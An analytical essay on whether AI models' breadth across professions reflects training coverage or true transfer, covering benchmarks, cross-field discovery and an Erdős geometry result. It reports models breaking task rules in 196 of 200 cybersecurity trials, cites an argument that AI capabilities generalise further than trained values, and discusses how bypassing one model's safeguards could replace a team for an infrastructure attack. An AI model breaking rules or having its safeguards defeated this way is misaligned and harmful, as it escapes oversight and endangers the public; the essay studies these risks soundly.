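Experts can perform badly because outcomes are hard to predict or because they rarely learn what happened, and AI has more room to improve on them in the second case. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala also discusses, say that long-term political events and the future prices of individual shares are close to unpredictable. No learner could do much better than the experts at predicting these. A parole officer, by contrast, may seldom hear what became of the people she assessed, but somebody keeps records of who was convicted again. A model trained on those records might find patterns that the officers never had a chance to learn.

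Intelligence analysis may be a similar case. The best amateurs in a large forecasting tournament reportedly predicted world events about 30% more accurately than professional analysts with access to secret information. Sotala warns that this figure comes from a newspaper columnist's unnamed source. If it is true, the professionals could have learned to forecast better than they did, and their reports would be the wrong thing for models to imitate.

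### How even the models are

On short tasks, models don't perform very unevenly across fields, at least by human standards, even though the record is so much better in some fields than in others. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, based on the real work of professionals with 14 years' experience on average. Judges compared each model's work with a professional's. In the first results, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports, the best model did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of 220 tasks. Models did particularly well at the work of rental clerks, stock clerks, sales managers and software developers. In later results, the best model reached about 74%. Presumably no human being could come close to that across all 44 occupations.

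OpenAI, which created GDPval, has since written a harder version with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The figure comes from OpenAI's internal test.

Models do much worse on long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models in eleven fields, and the best completed only 12% of the tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report on the results, says that models had up to eight hours for each task. In finance, for example, a model had to find what it needed among thousands of files. Only one model completed any of the finance tasks, and none completed any in law.

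The zero in law is less conclusive than it looks. If the 206 tasks were split evenly among the fields, each would have about 19. A model that could do one such task in ten would fail all 19 about 14% of the time, and different models probably fail the same difficult tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as a leading rival on another legal test, where each assignment comes with a detailed brief. Models may be able to do much legal work when told exactly what to produce.

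Safety filters also distort the comparison between fields. They stopped some models from doing tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first when the ranking left out the three affected fields. The companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they have some interest in finding things models can't do.

A lack of practice that programs can grade could explain why models do poorly in law and finance, but it doesn't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's results in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the model led overall but was bad at software engineering, even though programs can grade code more easily than almost any other professional work.

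Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as people do on tests of mental ability. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic skill at predicting language) explained the scores better than one.

Even a single strong factor in models' scores would not show that skill passes between fields. Suppose a developer trains one model on twice as much text in every field as another, and learning one field doesn't help with any other. The first model will still do better in every field, so scores in law and cardiology will rise and fall together. A person who studies law for more hours has fewer left for cardiology, whereas a developer with more money can train a model on more text in both.

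### Telling coverage from transfer

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a related point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can make a system good at almost any task if they give it enough training data or build in enough knowledge beforehand. Its skill then reveals little about how well it would learn something else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

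efficiency = skill gained × difficulty of the new tasks ÷ (knowledge built in + experience)

A model that has read a million legal documents and a student who has read a thousand may write equally good contracts, but the student has learned far more efficiently. That difference matters a great deal for predicting how either will do in a field new to both, though it doesn't matter to a client who needs a contract.

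An ordinary test can't reveal the difference. Imagine two models that both score 80% in ten fields, including law. One has learned each field separately, while the other carries over much of what it learns. To tell them apart, developers would have to train fresh copies without any law, test them on law, and then count how many legal examples each needs to catch up. The numbers here are invented:

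| Test | No transfer | Strong transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Law score after training on all ten fields | 80% | 80% |
| Law score after training on the other nine | 25%, the same as guessing | 50% |
| Legal examples then needed to reach 80% | 10,000 | 4,000 |

If a model with no professional training also needs 10,000 examples, then training in the nine other fields reduced the number of examples the second model needed by 60% but made no difference to the number the first needed. This is the measure Bransford and Schwartz wanted for people, applied here to a model whose training data is fully recorded.

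The experiment would be hard to run because legal material appears in writing on many other subjects. Newspapers report trials, and medical textbooks discuss negligence. Developers would have to remove all of this, and a model that scored well might still have seen something they missed. The result would also depend on how much they removed, since withholding only contract law tests much nearer transfer than withholding all of law. They would also need to control for format, because a model may improve in a new field just by learning how to lay out an answer.

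The reinforcement-learning experiments by Cheng and colleagues were only a partial test. The researchers withheld practice in the other fields, but their networks had already been trained on text about those fields.

Another approach is to invent tasks that can't have been in the training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation says that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He says it had improved both at solving unfamiliar environments and at learning them efficiently.

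This is much better evidence of transfer than a high score in law or medicine, because the model had to work out rules it hadn't seen. Training on many other puzzle games may still have covered this kind of task, even if it didn't include these particular games. The result also counts only the moves the model needed within a game, whereas Chollet's measure would include everything it had learned beforehand. A small game with fixed rules is also very different from a profession, which is often hard because there is so much to know.

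### Whether abilities spread further than values

The difference between coverage and transfer also matters for a claim about AI safety. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that as AI systems become more capable, their abilities will spread to new situations further than the values their developers trained into them. He reasons that the world corrects bad predictions and failed plans in every field, so a good general way of thinking works almost everywhere. Nothing similarly corrects goals that differ slightly from what the developers wanted. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the intelligence it produced was later good enough for space travel. But people didn't come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

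A single AI model can now do work from dozens of occupations, but developers trained it on material from those occupations. Its breadth may therefore reflect the range of its training material, and is no evidence that its abilities carry over from one field to another.

The inclusion of a field in the training data isn't evidence against Soares's claim either. Developers include law because they want a model that is good at law, not because they have found that skill in other fields fails to carry over. They would have included legal textbooks even if the model could have worked out much of the law without them. If a model did poorly in a field withheld from its training data, that would be evidence against the claim for that model, but Soares is mainly talking about systems more capable than those of 2022. He could reply that abilities will start to spread widely only later, which makes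 his claim hard to refute with the models available at any given time.

Good behaviour, like skill, can come from the range of situations covered in training. Developers train models to be honest and follow instructions in many situations, but a model that behaves well in all of them may not behave well in a new one. To test Soares's claim fairly, researchers would leave the same kind of situation out of training for both skill and good behaviour, then measure how far each fell.

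The alignment tasks in GDPx measure part of this. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. This result would bear on Soares's claim only if we also knew how often the same models break rules in situations like those they trained on, and how much of their skill they lose in new situations.

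## Whether knowing every field lets a model combine them

Even if skill in one field never made another easier to learn, knowing both could be more useful than knowing each separately. People in one field are sometimes puzzled by a problem that people in another solved years ago. A model that covers every field seems well placed to connect the problem with its solution.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

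In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis he had formed just by reading. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow and the skin turns white and numb. Researchers who studied the syndrome had reported that patients tend to have thicker blood, and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clump together more easily. Other researchers, mostly interested in heart disease, had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson suggested that fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's. The two groups didn't cite each other, so someone who followed only one of them would probably never have had the idea.

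The argument has only two steps, and Swanson wasn't an expert in either subject. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped some Raynaud's patients tolerate cold, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another illness. Swanson later linked magnesium with migraine in much the same way. He also helped write a computer program that listed the words two sets of articles shared, but the lists were long, and a person still had to pick out the few connections worth pursuing.

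### Counting the pairs

The economist Robin Hanson has spent much of his career applying ideas from some fields to problems in others. He thinks he has become more productive with age because each field he learns can be useful in combination with all the earlier ones. For someone who knows N fields:

pairs of fields = N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

| Fields known | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
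| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

One person could hope to master about five fields at most in a career. A model with expertise in a hundred fields would have 4,950 pairs of fields to explore (100 × 99 ÷ 2). Covering the same pairs would take 4,950 people who each knew two fields.

Hanson finds it odd that so few young people plan to learn many fields, and thinks they underestimate how much is known in other fields. His formula suggests another reason, which is that most of the benefit comes after more years of study than anyone has. A second field adds only one pair of fields to combine, while a hundredth adds 99. Someone who has just spent ten years on a second field has therefore gained little beyond knowledge of that field.

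In 2026 Hanson proposed that language models do the searching. A model would take two distant fields, check whether its knowledge of one contradicts its knowledge of the other, settle on a more consistent view, and move on to the next pair. He accepts that models may not reason well enough yet. Many of the contradictions might also be false alarms, because experts often don't write down when a rule in their field doesn't apply, even though they know. Some of the 4,950 pairs, such as chess and cardiology, may have nothing to offer each other.

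### Why models had made no such connections

In 2023 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would have noticed such connections, for example that a treatment for one condition should also work for another. By February 2025 Patel had still not received a good answer, according to *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. The post's writer had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but was less sure by 2025.

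The joke is partly right, because a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. But by 2025, millions of people had been asking models about their illnesses and research for two years. Most of them presumably asked about one subject at a time, and hardly anyone had worked through pairs of distant fields as Hanson proposes.

Models don't automatically join facts that they learned separately. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on invented facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born, then asked where the person's spouse was born. When the two facts had appeared only in separate documents, models that had to answer at once did no better than chance. They could answer if they wrote out the steps, or if both facts had appeared in the same document. In a 2025 revision, the researchers reported that models could sometimes join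 an invented fact to a well-known one without writing out the steps.

A model trained on separate articles about Raynaud's and fish oil might therefore have learned the facts Swanson combined without combining them. Writing out its reasoning would let it join the two facts, but only once that reasoning mentioned fish oil. Gick and Holyoak found that people have the same trouble with the fortress and the tumour.

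The opposite worry is that a model with knowledge of every field would connect each thought to millions of irrelevant ones. It would also have to select which specialties to draw on at each moment. Some human discoveries may even have depended on a person knowing the right two things and little else to distract them.

As a rough illustration, suppose a hundred fields each have 10,000 findings. There would then be 495 billion pairs of findings from different fields (4,950 pairs of fields × 10,000 × 10,000). A model that correctly dismissed 999 out of every 1,000 useless pairs would still be left with nearly 500 million false leads.

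Starting from a problem makes the search much smaller. Someone who wants to explain one finding about Raynaud's has to compare it with only 990,000 findings in the other 99 fields. Knowing more also doesn't necessarily make it harder to choose what to consider. Chess masters know more patterns than weaker players but consider no more moves. It is less clear whether anything similar works across fields, since masters learn which patterns matter by playing thousands of games.

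A model also doesn't need to find every connection between fields to be useful. A system that could draw on any ten of a hundred fields would do something no person can, even if it missed most of what the other ninety could contribute.

### A problem about distances

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

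Erdős found that a grid can give more pairs if the distance counted is longer than one step. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point can reach another at a distance of √65 by going one step across and eight up, or four across and seven up. Counting every direction, each point far from the edge has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes one unit therefore gives about 8n pairs one unit apart. Larger grids can use numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising, but extremely slowly.

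Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better:

Erdős's conjecture: pairs ≤ n^(1 + e), where e shrinks towards zero as n grows

The model's result: pairs ≥ n^(1 + δ), for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero

Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, he describes the gain as roughly one per cent each time the number of points doubles (2^0.014 is about 1.01). This gain compounds without limit, which Erdős had thought impossible.

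The improvement came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary numbers and how numbers factorise in them. Erdős's grid can be treated as one such extension, in which every point is a number. The model replaced it with an endless sequence of more complicated number systems. It used results about infinite class field towers to show that suitable systems exist. OpenAI says that number theorists knew these ideas well but that their relevance to plane geometry came as a great surprise.

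In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified, checked and commented on the proof. They confirm that the tools came from number theory, but their remarks also make the leap look smaller. Erdős's construction already relied on number theory, and other mathematicians had used the same kind of tower to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the new construction a natural generalisation of the original grid, though a highly non-trivial one.

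Bloom says people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers to complete the disproof. Only the last condition requires knowledge of a second field. If, for illustration, one mathematician in ten met each condition and the four were independent, one in 10,000 would meet them all. If every mathematician knew enough about class field towers, that would rise only to one in 1,000.

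Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, knew the number theory and had briefly tried to build a counterexample with it. He even thought of using increasingly complex number systems, which turned out to be the right idea. But such constructions are hard to think through and often fail, and he made no progress. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters". So breadth was necessary, but the model's ability to keep working on difficult constructions may have mattered just as much.

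The model also seems to have coped with irrelevant connections. Arul Shankar, who read its written reasoning, says it tried ideas from many parts of mathematics and dropped most of them quickly. Once it reached the crucial one, it worked through the details methodically. It also spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

Fields medalist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that this proof needs only a few, such as to look for a counterexample and to try a sequence of number systems like the one the model used. He thinks a celebrated earlier proof about a related problem would need many more. On this view, current models may be particularly good at proofs that draw on knowledge from distant fields but need few new ideas. Gowers doesn't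 expect that limit to last, and bets that models will soon solve problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

Daniel Litt thinks some well-known mathematical problems may stay open because solving them takes ideas from areas that most people working on them don't know. If so, he says, specialisation has kept mathematicians from doing some good work. Specialisation may also have held back the doctors who treated Raynaud's without reading about fish oil.

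A later experiment suggests that at least one other model already had the necessary knowledge. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of a model work on a problem together and carry partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. It reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the central idea of the proof after 15 rounds. This supports the view that people hadn't asked models in the right way, or for long enough. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false. If their instructions revealed this, they gave the model one of Gowers's hints. The run also ended in a 22-page draft rather than a proof that others have checked.

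None of this shows how often models succeed at combining fields. OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement is about the one the model solved. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result also leaves out the times AI has produced a proof that turned out to be wrong. Mathematicians can at least check a proof without running an experiment, which makes mathematics an unusually good place to look for unlikely connections.

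### A disputed discovery in biology

Patel's example had been a medical cure. In September 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, announced a discovery in biology, though not a cure. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its model, Claude, found the system with only general direction from scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study.

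One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to genes for the enzyme and for an unknown protein. Biologists had found CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that they turned into a gene-editing tool, through similar repeats. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and the extra protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them.

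Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's Russian summary of that report, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Rodríguez Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA molecules linked to them more than a year before the announcement. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

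Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and its biologists had no access to them. The first point doesn't answer Mestre, whose work was unpublished, but the other two would if true. Mestre says his group and Claude analysed data from the same 2022 experiment, so both could have reached the same result independently. Amodei has said that a team at Stanford also described a comparable but distinct system. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

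Either way, this was a deeper search within one field. Finding genes in viral DNA and noticing that a pattern resembles CRISPR are both ordinary molecular biology, and a group of specialists says it made the discovery first. Claude's advantage was speed, since an expert would have needed weeks or months to choose the 20 candidates. The discovery on the plane joined two areas of mathematics, but those are much closer to each other than law is to medicine.

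Both cases raise the question of who deserves credit when a model has read so much. Wood notes that the model's geometry paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. Readers normally assume that a person who leaves out such work didn't know about it, but a model has in some sense read nearly all of it.

Measuring how much knowledge of one field improves work in another would be more informative. In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) argues for a single model of the natural sciences but acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous way to measure this. She suggests comparing a model trained on one field and then another with a model trained only on the second field, using the same total computing power. In early tests, training on simulations of oceans or biological fluids helped a model with fluids in aerodynamics or astrophysics. This is real transfer, but the content account would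 predict it because those subjects share many physical laws.

### One system in place of a team

Wood believes that mathematicians with the expertise of those who wrote the remarks could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier. They would have needed about as much time as they later spent reading and thinking about the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a team before the model found the counterexample.

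This matters for forecasts of the harm AI could do. An attack on a power company might need someone who can break into computer networks, an engineer who understands the equipment, and someone who can write convincing messages to the staff, but none of them has to invent anything. A model that had learned each skill separately could replace all three, even if it never made an original connection between their fields.

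The need for a team is also a safeguard against harmful plans. The person in charge has to find specialists, pay them and trust them, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. If a plan needs five specialists, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing or reporting it, all five will go along with it only 17% of the time (0.7^5). A model's refusals aren't independent, so someone who gets past its safeguards once may gain access to all five skills. But a developer can monitor how people use a model and improve its safeguards for everyone at once, which nobody can do with human specialists.

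Replacing a team with one model also saves the time its members spend explaining things to one another. Hanson's formula applies here too, since five specialists form ten pairs who may need to talk. A model that knows all five subjects can check an engineering decision against a legal one without consulting another specialist.

But a model with a serious weakness in one field can't replace the whole team. If it has a 90% chance of being good enough in each of five fields, and these chances are independent, it has only a 59% chance of being good enough in all five. Models fail most of the long professional tasks in GDPx, so many projects probably still need people. Even so, a group that needs one specialist is easier to assemble than one that needs five, so the risk can rise well before a model can do everything.

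Forecasters should therefore treat models' breadth as a risk even before models make inventive connections. Predictions of a burst of scientific discovery depend much more on such connections, and on how quickly people can test them. The trial of fish oil came three years after Swanson's article, and a model that had the idea in an afternoon would still have needed a trial in patients to test it.
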